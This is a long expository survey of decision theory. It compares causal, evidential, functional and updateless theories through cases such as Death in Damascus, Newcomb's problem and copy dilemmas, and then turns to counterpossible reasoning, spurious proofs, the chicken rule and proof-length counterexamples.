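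When he is near Aleppo, this makes going to Damascus look almost certain to save him. If he turns round and nears Damascus, the same becomes true of going to Aleppo. Whichever city he reaches, he will think he should have gone to the other.

In Paul Weirich and William Harper's causal version of ratificationism, an option is *ratifiable* if it has the highest causal expected utility assuming the agent takes it. Neither city is ratifiable. If the man can toss a coin whose outcome Death can't foresee, tossing it is ratifiable. Frank Arntzenius and Joyce think deliberation in such cases should end in a state of balance, which here gives each city a probability of 50%. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation is supposed to end in a choice.

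J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett propose comparing how *un*ratifiable the options are. Each option's score is its value minus the alternative's, both calculated on the assumption that the agent takes the option. If the ride to Aleppo costs 1, staying scores 0 − 9 = −9 and leaving scores −1 − 10 = −11, so the man should stay. The answer is definite, but Gallow himself argues that any theory that removes instability must reject the sure-thing principle, a form of dominance. This is a serious drawback for a causal theory, because the best-known argument for the causal view is based on dominance.

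### Bets on the past and on the laws

The causal calculation is least attractive in Ahmed's case of Alice, who must choose between two bets on whether the past was such as to cause her to take the second. If *r* is her probability that it was, the first bet is worth 11*r* − 1 and the second 11*r* − 10. The first is worth more for every *r*, just as two-boxing is for every *q*, although she is almost certain to lose if she takes it.

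Ahmed has a companion case about the laws of nature. An agent is highly confident of *L*, a deterministic system of laws. It must either affirm or deny *L*, and it wants only to say something true, so it should obviously affirm *L*. Suppose that *L* is true and the agent is about to affirm it. To determine what would happen if the agent denied *L* instead, Lewis's method keeps the past as it was. But that past and *L* together lead to the agent affirming *L*, so in a world with the same past where the agent denies *L*, *L* is false and the denial is true. Kment proves that, on this method, denying *L* would be true whenever affirming it would be, so affirming *L* never has the higher expected utility.

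Cian Dorr instead holds the laws fixed and lets the past differ slightly, all the way back. This gives sensible answers to both of Ahmed's bets, but Kment constructs another bet against it. The agent bets on whether the laws lead from the state the universe was actually in at noon yesterday to the agent keeping its arm down. If they do, raising the arm wins $10 and keeping it down wins $1. If they don't, raising it loses $1 and keeping it down loses $10. On Dorr's view, the agent's choice makes no difference to whether the laws lead there, so raising the arm is $9 better either way. But an agent certain of determinism knows that if it raises its arm, it will lose $1.

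These oddities also arise outside bets. In *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, Schwarz discusses Dorr's example of Frank, who has devoted his life to defending a deterministic system of laws and is fairly sure he won't give $1,000 to charity. By Lewis's method, if Frank did give the money, the laws would be different and his life's work would be mistaken, so he has a strong reason not to donate. If Frank had instead defended a very specific claim about the past, Dorr's method would give him the same absurd reason.

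Counting only what the act would *cause* doesn't avoid the problem, even though a donation doesn't cause the laws to fail. Jordan Howard Sobel defined expected utility with a causal conditional of this kind. Suppose that Frank must affirm or deny the laws. He wants Tim to have true beliefs, and Tim will believe whatever Frank says. By Lewis's method, a denial would cause Tim to have a true belief, so Frank should deny the laws even on the strictly causal reading. Schwarz adds that if Sobel's restriction ever excludes a possibility, the weights no longer add up to one. The expected utility of doing *A* could then be below 1 for an agent that cares only about doing *A* and values that at 1.

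Adam Elga proved in 2022 that the conflict doesn't depend on the details of either method. Let *D* be a deterministic theory that the agent strongly believes, and let *H* say that the past was of a kind that, given *D*, leads to the agent raising its hand. The agent faces two problems:

- In the *theory bet*, raising the hand pays if *D* is true, and keeping it down pays the same amount if *D* is false.
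- In the *box problem*, the agent gets a large prize if *H* is true, whatever it does, and a small extra prize for keeping its hand down.

It seems that the agent should raise its hand in the theory bet. The box problem is a Newcomb problem, so a causal theorist keeps the hand down, however small the extra prize. Write *P*_R for the agent's probabilities on the supposition that it raises its hand and *P*_N for those on the supposition that it doesn't. The two choices together require

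$$P_R(D) \le P_R(H) \le P_N(H) \le P_N(\text{not } D) < P_R(D)$$

which is impossible, since it puts *P*_R(*D*) below itself. The link between *P*_R(*D*) and *P*_R(*H*) holds because a raised hand and *D* together imply *H*. The link between *P*_N(*H*) and *P*_N(not *D*) holds because *H* with the hand down implies that *D* is false. The middle inequality is what the box problem requires when the extra prize can be as small as we like, and the strict inequality at the end is what the theory bet requires. An agent that holds the past fixed gives up the theory bet. One that holds the laws fixed takes one box.

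### What the replies give up

Joyce argues that the agent faces no real decision if *D* is true, because one of its apparent options is then impossible, so it should choose as if *D* were false. Kment objects with the example of a bet on determinism itself. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing otherwise. Betting against determinism loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 otherwise. Kment extends Joyce's reasoning to this case and concludes that it would tell someone almost certain of determinism to bet against it to win $1.

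Fusco accepts Elga's algebra but denies that the agent must use the same probabilities in both problems. In her example, a traveler in Hoboken can stay or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it forecast staying and $15 in Secaucus if it forecast leaving. If the traveler is 75% confident of staying, staying is worth $7.50 to her and leaving $3.75, and staying looks even better as she grows more confident that she will stay. In a second version, the traveler gets $20 if the predictor forecast staying, plus $5 if she goes to Secaucus. This is a Newcomb problem, so she should go. She starts with the same probabilities in both versions, but the prizes lead her to different choices and so to different final probabilities. Fusco thinks the same can happen in Elga's pair of problems. Her own rule allows any ratifiable option, so the agent's initial opinion about what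 it will do no longer determines what it should do, and more than one option may be permissible.

This may not be enough. Suppose the agent has become certain that it will raise its hand in the theory bet, and is 90% confident of *D*. If it holds the past fixed, supposing that the hand stays down makes *D* false even where *D* is actually true. The bet against *D* then looks almost certain to win, and raising the hand isn't ratifiable. Holding the laws fixed solves this but leads to one-boxing again in the box problem. Fusco takes no side on whether the past or the laws would be different, but neither rule seems to give both of her answers, even with changing probabilities.

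Kment holds the past *and* the laws fixed, along with everything else that the decision doesn't affect. Determinism may make an option incompatible with those facts, so he evaluates each option on the assumption that it is compatible with them. If *w* is the probability, on that assumption, that the unaffected facts determine whether the agent does *A*, his formula is

$$U(A) = w \, EU_{\text{evidential}}(A) + (1 - w)\, EU_{\text{causal}}(A)$$

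with each expected utility calculated on the matching assumption about whether the act is determined. Alice, who is certain that her choice is determined, should take the second bet. But Kment has to give up the general dominance principle, and he recommends one-boxing to anyone certain that the choice is determined, whether or not the predictor is infallible.

The change can be abrupt. With a 99% reliable forecast and an agent that gives the full box a probability of 0.5, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000 if the past and laws fix one option's chance at 0.9999. If they fix the choice completely, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Kment replies that the relevant conditional probabilities jump just as abruptly. This explains the jump, but if the agent also thinks it is equally likely to choose either option, his formula favors one-boxing once the agent's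 probability that the choice is determined exceeds about 0.2%. The formula then favors two-boxing only for people who are almost certain that determinism of this kind is false.

Causal theorists disagree about what to call their theory. Brian Hedden would rename it "counterfactual decision theory" because, as the button case shows, an act can have good results without having good effects. Gallow thinks the old name is adequate. Wolfgang Spohn gives a causal model of Newcomb's problem that separates the decision from its execution, and argues that causal decision theory then recommends one-boxing. If a predictor insisted that an agent use "the causal counterfactual", the agent would still have to decide which events to treat as causes, and whether the past or the laws would have been different if it had acted otherwise.

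## The logical view: supposing that the decision procedure gives a different answer

The logical reading begins from the answer that the agent's decision procedure gives, rather than from the agent's act, as the evidential and causal readings do. The agent's act, an accurate forecast of it and the act of any exact copy of the agent all vary with the procedure's answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, but they match because both compute the same sum. If we suppose that the sum were different, we should suppose that both displays would be different too. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that match is a mere correlation, because if one owner had bought a green calculator, the other calculator would still be pink. Yudkowsky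 and Soares say that two systems computing the same function *subjunctively depend* on that function. They count causal dependence as a special case, because someone who writes down what one calculator shows would also write something different if the sum were different.

FDT supposes that the agent's decision procedure gives a certain answer, which is not quite the same as supposing "I do *A*". Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, which grew out of his referee report on the paper, illustrates the difference with blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer approaches only people it expects to pay. If the agent's procedure gives the answer "refuse", the blackmailer probably stays away, and the agent never refuses anybody. FDT can therefore give refusing a high score because of scenarios in which the agent doesn't refuse. No ordinary reading of "if I refuse" allows this, since it is trivially true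 that if I refuse, I refuse.

### From timeless to functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started the forum LessWrong, called his first version of this idea *timeless decision theory*. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) wrote that he was developing an alternative because there seemed little hope of Yudkowsky publishing soon. *Timeline of decision theory* dates Wei Dai's post to 13 August, five months after Nesov's counterfactual mugging. Yudkowsky published his own account in 2010.

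Wei Dai imagines an AI's decision algorithm that has access to its own source code *S* and a string *X* recording all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm must choose an output string *Y*. Dai's theory evaluates each possible output by supposing that *S* returns that output on input *X*. Unlike timeless decision theory, it doesn't first use *X* to rule out the situations that the agent now knows it isn't in, which is why it became known as *updateless* decision theory.

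In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen the losing coin toss gains nothing in its actual situation by paying Omega. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a forum wiki entry, notes that causal and evidential agents both refuse at that point, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. An updateless agent evaluates paying as it would have beforehand.

Wei Dai later changed the theory so that the agent chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a mapping *f* as

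$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

where *E* ranges over the possible histories of the world and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the weight that the agent gives to history *E* on the supposition that it implements *f*. The agent finds the best mapping before looking at its input and then does whatever the mapping prescribes for that input.

The change matters when copies need to act differently. Suppose Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and pays both only if one says "A" and the other says "B". A copy that considers only its own answer has no reason to prefer either letter, so both may say "A" and win nothing. If each copy instead picks the best mapping from numbers to letters, and both break ties the same way, both can choose "1 says A, 2 says B".

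### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They built FDT on Pearl's causal models and his *do* operation. Their formula is

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\mathbb{E}\big(V\mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big)$$

Its terms are:

- *P* is the agent's probabilities. They cover mathematical facts as well as physical ones, so *P* can contain a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, with most of its probability on 7336.
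- *G* is a diagram of what depends on what. Some of its arrows run from causes to effects, and others from a mathematical fact to whatever depends on it.
- *x* is what the agent has observed.
- The expression with underlined letters is a variable inside the agent's model, which stands for the answer that its procedure gives to these inputs. The agent doesn't need to know the answer in order to have a variable for it.
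- *do*(… = *a*) sets that variable to the action *a* and recalculates everything that depends on it according to *G*.
- *V* is the utility of the outcome, 𝔼 is its probability-weighted average, and "argmax" picks the action with the highest average.

In the same notation, causal decision theory is

$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\mathbb{E}\big(V\mid do(\mathrm{Act}=a),\;\mathrm{Obs}=x\big)$$

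A functional agent differs from a causal agent in two ways. It sets the answer of its decision procedure rather than its physical act. It also uses what it has observed only to pick out the right variable, "what my procedure answers on seeing *x*", whereas a causal agent conditions on the observation.

Because the formulas are so similar, some people see FDT as a way of describing problems rather than a rival theory. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) quotes a correspondent who thinks that people's decision theories are fine, but that people don't know how to formalise problems with very good predictors. On this view, standard methods give the right answer once FDT supplies the missing description.

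Much then depends on *G*. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for the non-causal arrows, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. The agent must also suppose that a fixed function gives an output it provably doesn't give.

### Newcomb's problem and a dilemma between copies

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, a functional agent's diagram has arrows from its decision procedure's answer to both its act and the predictor's forecast. Setting the answer to "one box" gives the opaque box a 0.99 probability of being full, and setting the answer to "both" gives it a probability of 0.01.

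In the prisoner's dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor gives way to an exact psychological copy of the agent. The two are in separate rooms and can't communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way. These are the agent's winnings:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

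The amounts are those of Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in place of the forecast. David Lewis had pointed out in 1979 that the two problems share a structure. Let *q* be a causal agent's probability that the opaque box is full and *r* its probability that the copy cooperates. With utility equal to dollars, the three readings give these expected utilities:

| | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate | Defect |
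|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 990,000 | 11,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Causal | 1,000,000*q* | 1,000,000*q* + 1,000 | 1,000,000*r* | 1,000,000*r* + 1,000 |
| Functional | 990,000 | 11,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

As with the two prisoners in the previous section, a causal agent defects and an evidential one cooperates. The causal agent's copy defects too, so each gets $1,000. A functional agent compares only two scenarios, one where both cooperate and one where both defect, because one procedure can't give two answers to the same problem.

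The evidential and functional rows are identical, but the two theories can disagree about the smoking lesion. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth 1,000 and escaping cancer 1,000,000. The lesion doesn't compute anything about the agent's reasoning, so a functional agent gives the same probability *n* of escaping cancer whichever answer it supposes its decision procedure gives. Its expected utility is 1,000,000*n* + 1,000 for smoking and 1,000,000*n* for abstaining, so it smokes. An evidential agent without the tickle defence abstains.

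Many philosophers have thought that no consistent agent could take one box and also smoke. Yudkowsky argues that the problems differ by considering a causal agent that can bind itself in advance. Before the forecast, this agent would bind itself to take one box, but not to stop smoking, because quitting wouldn't prevent the cancer. A causal theorist can recognise this difference, but it doesn't settle what an agent should do when it has made no commitment and the predictor has already gone.

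### Two choices that are easy to confuse

FDT's formula changes both the type of "if" and the treatment of observations. To see which change produces which verdict, we need a problem in which the agent observes something relevant.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put $1 million in the second box only if it forecast that the agent would leave the $1,000 in the first box on seeing the million. The forecast is about what the agent would do on seeing the million because, if it were just about the agent's choice, an agent could make every forecast wrong by taking both boxes when the million was there and only the second box when it wasn't. Should an agent that sees the million still leave the $1,000?

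An evidential agent takes both boxes, because it can see the contents and its choice is no longer evidence about them. A causal agent takes both, as usual, because its choice cannot change the contents. FDT recommends taking only one, which may seem to follow from the logical "if".

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show that it isn't. A *mechanised* causal graph has an extra variable for whatever governs each ordinary one. The agent's act *A* thus gets a second variable *R*, its decision rule, which fixes what it does on each possible observation. The forecast depends on *R*. An updateful agent evaluates acts and conditions on its observation *x*, while an updateless agent evaluates rules and doesn't condition on *x*. Combining these with the three types of "if" gives six theories:

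| Theory | Expected utility | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Copy dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential (EDT) | $E(U \mid A, x)$ | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateful causal (CDT) | $E(U \mid do(A), x)$ | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful functional | $E(U \mid do(A), x)$, logical graph | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | $E(U \mid R)$ | one box | one box | cooperate |
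| Updateless causal | $E(U \mid do(R))$ | one box | one box | defect |
| Updateless functional (FDT) | $E(U \mid do(R))$, logical graph | one box | one box | cooperate |

With transparent boxes, all three updateful theories take both boxes and all three updateless theories take one, whichever "if" they use. An agent could therefore accept the logical "if" and still take the $1,000 that it can see. In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, the choice depends on the "if" instead, and both causal theories defect while the other four cooperate. Being updateless makes no difference there because the agent has nothing to observe.

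Updateless agents do better on average with transparent boxes. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million expects 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 before it looks. An agent that would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million, but take it if the million were missing, expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. However, when the second agent sees the million, it gives up $1,000 that it could have taken as well.

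The updateless causal theory takes one box in the original Newcomb's problem because the agent's rule comes before the forecast and influences it. In the dilemma between copies, MacDermott and colleagues suppose that the two agents have the same source code, which a computer turns into a working rule for each of them. Physically changing one agent's rule doesn't change the other's, so the causal theory still defects. In the *logical* graph, the agent supposes that the code yields a different rule wherever it runs, so the copy's rule changes too.

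This verdict on Newcomb's problem seems to depend on how the predictor works. If the predictor studies the agent's finished rule, the rule influences the forecast. If it runs its own copy of the source code, the forecast is related to the agent's rule in the same way as the copy's choice, and an updateless causal agent should take both boxes. But when the rule physically influences the forecast, an agent can take account of a predictor's question about what it *would* do and still use a causal "if".

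The three types of "if" also require different knowledge. To estimate evidential probabilities, we could watch similar agents face the problem and record their choices and winnings. To estimate causal probabilities, we could assign acts to such agents at random, provided the predictor couldn't foresee the assignments. MacDermott and colleagues can't name any observation or experiment that would supply functional probabilities, even in principle. They say that finding them would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

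### Whether two systems run the same procedure

The arrows in *G* must show which other systems run the agent's procedure. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that no fact settles which systems do. The paper's example is a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign when ours doesn't and omits it when ours does. If the minus sign means there what it means here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If people there write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative ones without, it runs the same algorithm in a different notation. MacAskill thinks that there are just two physical processes, and that whether they run the same algorithm is a matter of interpretation. Even when a predictor simulates the agent, FDT would then recommend one box under one interpretation of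 the simulation's symbols and both boxes under another.

Accounts of computation usually say that a physical system runs an algorithm if we can map its states onto the algorithm's states. But such maps are easy to find, so a system may run very many algorithms at once. MacAskill imagines that a process in the US economy happens to match the agent's procedure. The agent would then have to suppose that the economy changes with its choice between boxes, though the economy is clearly irrelevant to that choice. He adds that we could make a lesion more like a predictor in tiny steps, and that it is implausible for the right choice to switch at one of them.

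The blogger Bentham's Bulldog raises a related problem in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). A predictor probably runs an algorithm that is similar to the agent's but not identical. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is also no fact about whether the predictor's algorithm would give a different answer if the agent's did, so FDT would make no recommendation for most predictors.

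Using correlation to repair FDT turns it into updateless EDT. The agent would ask what it would expect the predictor to have done if it learned that its algorithm takes both boxes, but it would then also have to treat smoking as evidence of the lesion. Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't avoid this. Bentham's Bulldog imagines an algorithm that checks whether someone has the lesion and, if so, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. The agent's answer is then correlated with that algorithm's output, so under the restricted rule the agent still shouldn't smoke.

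How damaging this is depends on why someone wants FDT. MacDermott and colleagues also think that updateless EDT avoids FDT's problem of where to get its probabilities, and that the two disagree only in problems such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider badly defined. They therefore think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute. Yudkowsky and Soares can't easily agree, because they present the smoking lesion as a problem that FDT gets right and EDT gets wrong.

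Even if we could say exactly which systems run the agent's procedure, we might have to count too many of them. In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to never existing. So FDT recommends that he have children, while a causal agent remains childless and lives much better.

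A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's post replied to the calculator example by citing David Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation. The reader took the two calculators to run one algorithm with different labels. This seems a reasonable reply about notation, but it doesn't settle how the answers of two different algorithms would vary together. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, another response to Bentham's Bulldog, argues that FDT's recommendations are right and leaves the question of definition to others.

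### Pragmatic FDT

A further reply from 2026 gives up the attempt to define sameness in general. *Pragmatic FDT* uses a correspondence between two systems only when the agent can find it, test it and gain by acting on it. Let *f* be the agent's decision procedure, considered as a map from inputs to outputs, and let *g* be some process in the world. The two correspond if there is a reversible relabelling *φ* of inputs and outputs such that

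$$g = \phi \circ f \circ \phi^{-1}$$

That is, we get *g*'s output by translating its input into *f*'s terms, applying *f*, and translating the result back. For the two calculators, *φ* leaves the inputs unchanged and switches the minus sign on the outputs. The correspondence may cover only some inputs, as when two thermostats turn on the heating under the same conditions but otherwise behave differently.

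The agent then decides in four steps:

1. It finds the action that CDT recommends and that action's expected utility, which serve as a baseline.
2. It searches for correspondences between its own procedure and parts of the world that are likely to be real.
3. For each one, it finds the input–output map with the highest expected utility, supposing that its choice also sets the corresponding process. It gives this supposition a weight equal to the probability that the correspondence is real, and gives the remaining weight to what CDT would expect.
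4. If the best map found in this way beats the baseline, the agent adopts it. If none does, the agent follows CDT.

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem is 90% confident that the predictor used a faithful simulation of it. It also expects causal agents to find the opaque box empty, so its causal probability for a full box is 0.01. The baseline, taking both boxes, is then worth $11,000. One-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $10,000 = $901,000, so the agent takes one box.

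The fourth step has a flaw if we apply it literally. If the causal probability of a full box were 0.9995, the baseline would be $1,000,500 and one-boxing would be worth $999,950, so the agent would take both boxes even though it is 90% confident that a simulation has already done the same and left it with $1,000. Scoring two-boxing by the third step as well fixes this, because the value of two-boxing falls to $100,950.

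For the second step, the agent can use ordinary methods. It can recognise an exact copy, or the same code on another machine. If it can't see inside a system, it can give that system and the one it is being compared with many different inputs, and look for one on which they disagree. It can also use randomised trials to check that a supposed predictor isn't relying on something merely correlated with two-boxing, such as a gene.

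This resolves the calculator example, since a relabelling that an agent can find and reverse makes no difference to what it should do. It also resolves the economy example, at least in practice. Someone could match past economic events to an agent's past thoughts, but the match would be unlikely to hold for new inputs, and the agent would have no way to benefit from it.

Testing on new inputs also distinguishes the lesion-detecting algorithm from a simulation of the agent. If we change the problem, for example by making smoking unpleasant, the agent's answer may change. If it does, a simulation given the new problem will change its answer too, but a detector that responds only to the lesion will not. We can discover this difference from how the two systems behave, without a theory of impossible worlds.

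For copies and faithful simulations, then, the reply largely answers the charge that FDT makes no definite recommendation. It is weaker for systems that only resemble the agent. The prisoner in the previous section was 80% confident that her like-minded partner would choose as she did. The four steps don't determine whether that confidence reflects a correspondence between their procedures or only the effects of a shared upbringing, and she may be unable to run the tests that could distinguish the two. Under pragmatic FDT, agents who differ in their ability to find correspondences may rightly decide differently. This makes the rule usable, but it abandons the idea that what depends on an agent's procedure is settled independently of the agent's search.

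Procreation also remains a problem if the son has good evidence about how his father decided and evaluates his options without first taking his own existence into account. The third step still assumes that an agent's choice can set the answer of a simulation that has already finished running, which causal theorists deny. Tests can show that the agent and the simulation agree on every problem anyone has tried, but a causal theorist can accept all those results and still reject the assumption.

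## How to suppose that a procedure does what it provably does not do

An agent may accept that its choice settles what its copies and simulations do. To compare its options, it must still work out what would happen under each answer its procedure might give, but a deterministic procedure gives only one. If the procedure answers "one box", the supposition that it answers "both boxes" contradicts a mathematical fact, just as "6288 + 1048 = 7337" does. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement (the *principle of explosion*). We could therefore derive from the false supposition both that the opaque box is full and that it is empty.

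Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible if-clause a *counterpossible*, and some counterpossibles seem sensible. Soares and Fallenstein give an example from computer science in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. If P equalled NP (roughly, if computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check), the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. This would still seem true even if someone proved that P doesn't equal NP. But nobody has a general method for picking out the sensible counterpossibles, and Soares and Fallenstein aren't sure that one exists.

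### Letting a proof do the supposing

One approach is to use ordinary logic and hope that explosion does no harm. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that has its own source code and a program describing its environment. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through its actions, looking for a proof that the action implies the outcome, and takes the first action that has one. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. "Implies" here means the *material conditional*, written *A* → *B*, which is false only when *A* is true and *B* is false, and so is true whenever *A* is false.

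Suppose this agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. It gets 3 by defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 by cooperating with a defector. It finds no proof that either action yields 3, because the copy always acts as the agent does. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates. Nobody has to draw a diagram showing which parts of the world run the agent's procedure, because the proof itself links the copy's action to the agent's. The method requires the agent to know whether a proof exists, which no computer can determine in general, so it is a definition of a good choice and not a practical program.

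The method goes wrong when we use it to evaluate some other programs. Let High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and take a program that always outputs Low. PA proves that the program doesn't output Med, so by explosion it also proves that if the program outputs Med, it gets 3. If we check Med before High, we conclude that Med is the program's best action. An agent that can reason about its own code can make the same error, so the problem remains even if a program this simple has no options to evaluate. Soares and Fallenstein raise a similar doubt when they ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

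### The $5 and $10 problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill from a table, and it gets whichever it takes. It knows this, and it knows its own source code. It decides by searching for a proof of a pair of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

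This looks like a sensible way to get the $10. But let *S* be the pair "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose PA proves *S*. The agent, if it searches for long enough, finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of *S* is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half of *S* is true as well, because its if-clause is false.
4. So if PA proves *S*, then *S* is true. PA can carry out this reasoning about the agent's code, so PA proves "if PA proves *S*, then *S*".
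5. By Löb's theorem, whenever PA proves a statement of that form, it also proves *S* itself.
6. The agent therefore finds a proof of *S* and takes the $5.

The agent has proved "If I take the $10, I get $0", which is true as a material conditional, but only because the agent won't take the $10. It won't take the $10 because it has proved this conditional. Decision theorists call such a proof *spurious*.

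Soares and Fallenstein's agent avoids this trap because it looks for the best outcome first. It proves from the rules that taking the $10 yields $10, then stops searching. They credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with a more general argument. If PA proved that this agent won't take some action, PA would also prove, by explosion, that the action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then have to take either that action, which would contradict the proof, or another that provably leads to the best outcome. So spurious proofs never lead it to a worse outcome. The argument covers only an agent evaluating itself, and only outcomes that it can prove. If outcomes depend on chance, the agent would need the expected utility conditional on taking an action, which brings back the problem of actions with probability zero.

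### Doing the opposite of what you prove

Another remedy is to stop the agent from ever proving what it will do. Under the *chicken rule*, the agent first checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action, and if so, it takes that action immediately. With two actions, this means doing the opposite of whatever it proves it will do. If PA is consistent, the agent never finds such a proof, because it would then take the action and make the proof's conclusion false.

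The rule also prevents *S* from being proved. PA proves from the rules of the problem that taking the $10 yields $10, so a proof of *S* would give a proof that the agent doesn't take the $10. If the agent found that proof, it would take the $10, which contradicts what was proved.

The chicken rule prevents only the agent itself from proving what it will do. An observer with stronger axioms can prove the agent's action, and can therefore prove every material conditional that supposes the other action. Similarly, an agent with limited computing time can rule out only the proofs it has time to find. Even if the rule keeps an agent from proving that it won't take an action, the agent may still prove a misleading conditional about what follows from that action.

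### Trusting the shorter proof

In the $5 and $10 problem, the sensible conditional is much easier to prove than the spurious one. "If I take the $10, I get $10" follows directly from the rules, whereas "if I take the $10, I get $0" requires an argument about the agent's whole search. Researchers at a MIRI workshop built on this difference, in work written up by Scott Garrabrant. They conjectured that if PA has a short proof of *A* → *B*, and the shortest proof of *A* → not-*B* is much longer or doesn't exist, then *B* is what would really happen if *A* were true. Nobody has defined "much longer" or "really" exactly, so we can test the conjecture only on cases where intuition is clear.

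*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* provides such a case. It consists of a universe *U* and an agent *A*, which work as follows:

```
U:  action 2 pays 5
    action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent, and 0 if it is not

A:  if PA proves "A takes action 1 → U pays 10", take action 1
    otherwise, take action 2
```

PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, so it seems clear that the agent would get 10 by taking action 1. But PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. To see why, we can add to PA the assumption *H* that the agent takes action 1 and gets something other than 0.

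1. Given *H*, PA is consistent, since otherwise action 1 would have paid 0.
2. Given *H*, the agent's search succeeded, since it takes action 1 only in that case. PA can verify a successful search, so PA proves that the agent takes action 1. Together with the statement that the search found, this gives a proof that the agent gets 10.
3. PA therefore proves *H*. As PA is consistent, PA with *H* added is consistent too.
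4. So PA with *H* added proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do this, so PA refutes *H*.

PA does not prove the opposite conditional. It can't prove its own consistency, so it can't rule out the case where it is inconsistent, every search succeeds, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent took action 1, it would get 0 and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

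The conjecture still fails if we limit the length of the agent's search. PA can then prove that action 1 pays 10, but only by running the agent, showing that it takes action 2, and using the fact that the if-clause "the agent takes action 1" is false. That proof must be longer than the limit, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The proof that action 1 pays 0 is far shorter.

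The second step is mistaken because it argues from the action back to the search that caused it. The woman at the edge of the cliff made the same mistake when she inferred from her jump that she must have a parachute. Pearl's method prevents such inferences by cutting the arrows into the action, but PA has no arrows to cut. The counterexample also shows why the chicken rule isn't enough. PA doesn't prove that this agent won't take action 1, so the misleading conditional doesn't come from explosion.

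An agent that follows the chicken rule also does badly in this universe. Suppose it otherwise takes action 2 if it proves *T*, the statement that action 1 would yield 0, and takes action 1 if it doesn't. If PA proves *T*, the agent takes action 1 only if the chicken rule forces it to, which happens only if PA has proved that the agent won't take action 1. PA would then be inconsistent, and action 1 would yield 0. So *T* is true if PA proves it, and by Löb's theorem PA proves it. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5, although PA is consistent and action 1 yields 10 in this universe. Forum writers know a version of this puzzle as Troll Bridge, in which a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it because of inconsistent reasoning.

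*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the conjecture by measuring how far a statement lies from a set of axioms, but a further counterexample refuted that version too. *Counterfactual Induction* describes a variant of *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time, in which proof length determines what happens in impossible worlds. This gives definite answers, which a predictor could use as well as an agent. But giving definite answers doesn't address the counterexample to the original conjecture, which also gave a definite answer in that case, but the wrong one.

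### Cutting links and forgetting

If the trouble comes from reasoning backwards, an agent needs a logical counterpart of Pearl's *do* operation. Hebbar (2026) proposes one in *Operationalizing FDT*, starting from Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver who predicts people reliably will take him to town only if the traveller is going to pay on arrival. Rescue is worth 1,000 to the traveller and paying costs him 1. He is now in town, and the driver can't force him to pay.

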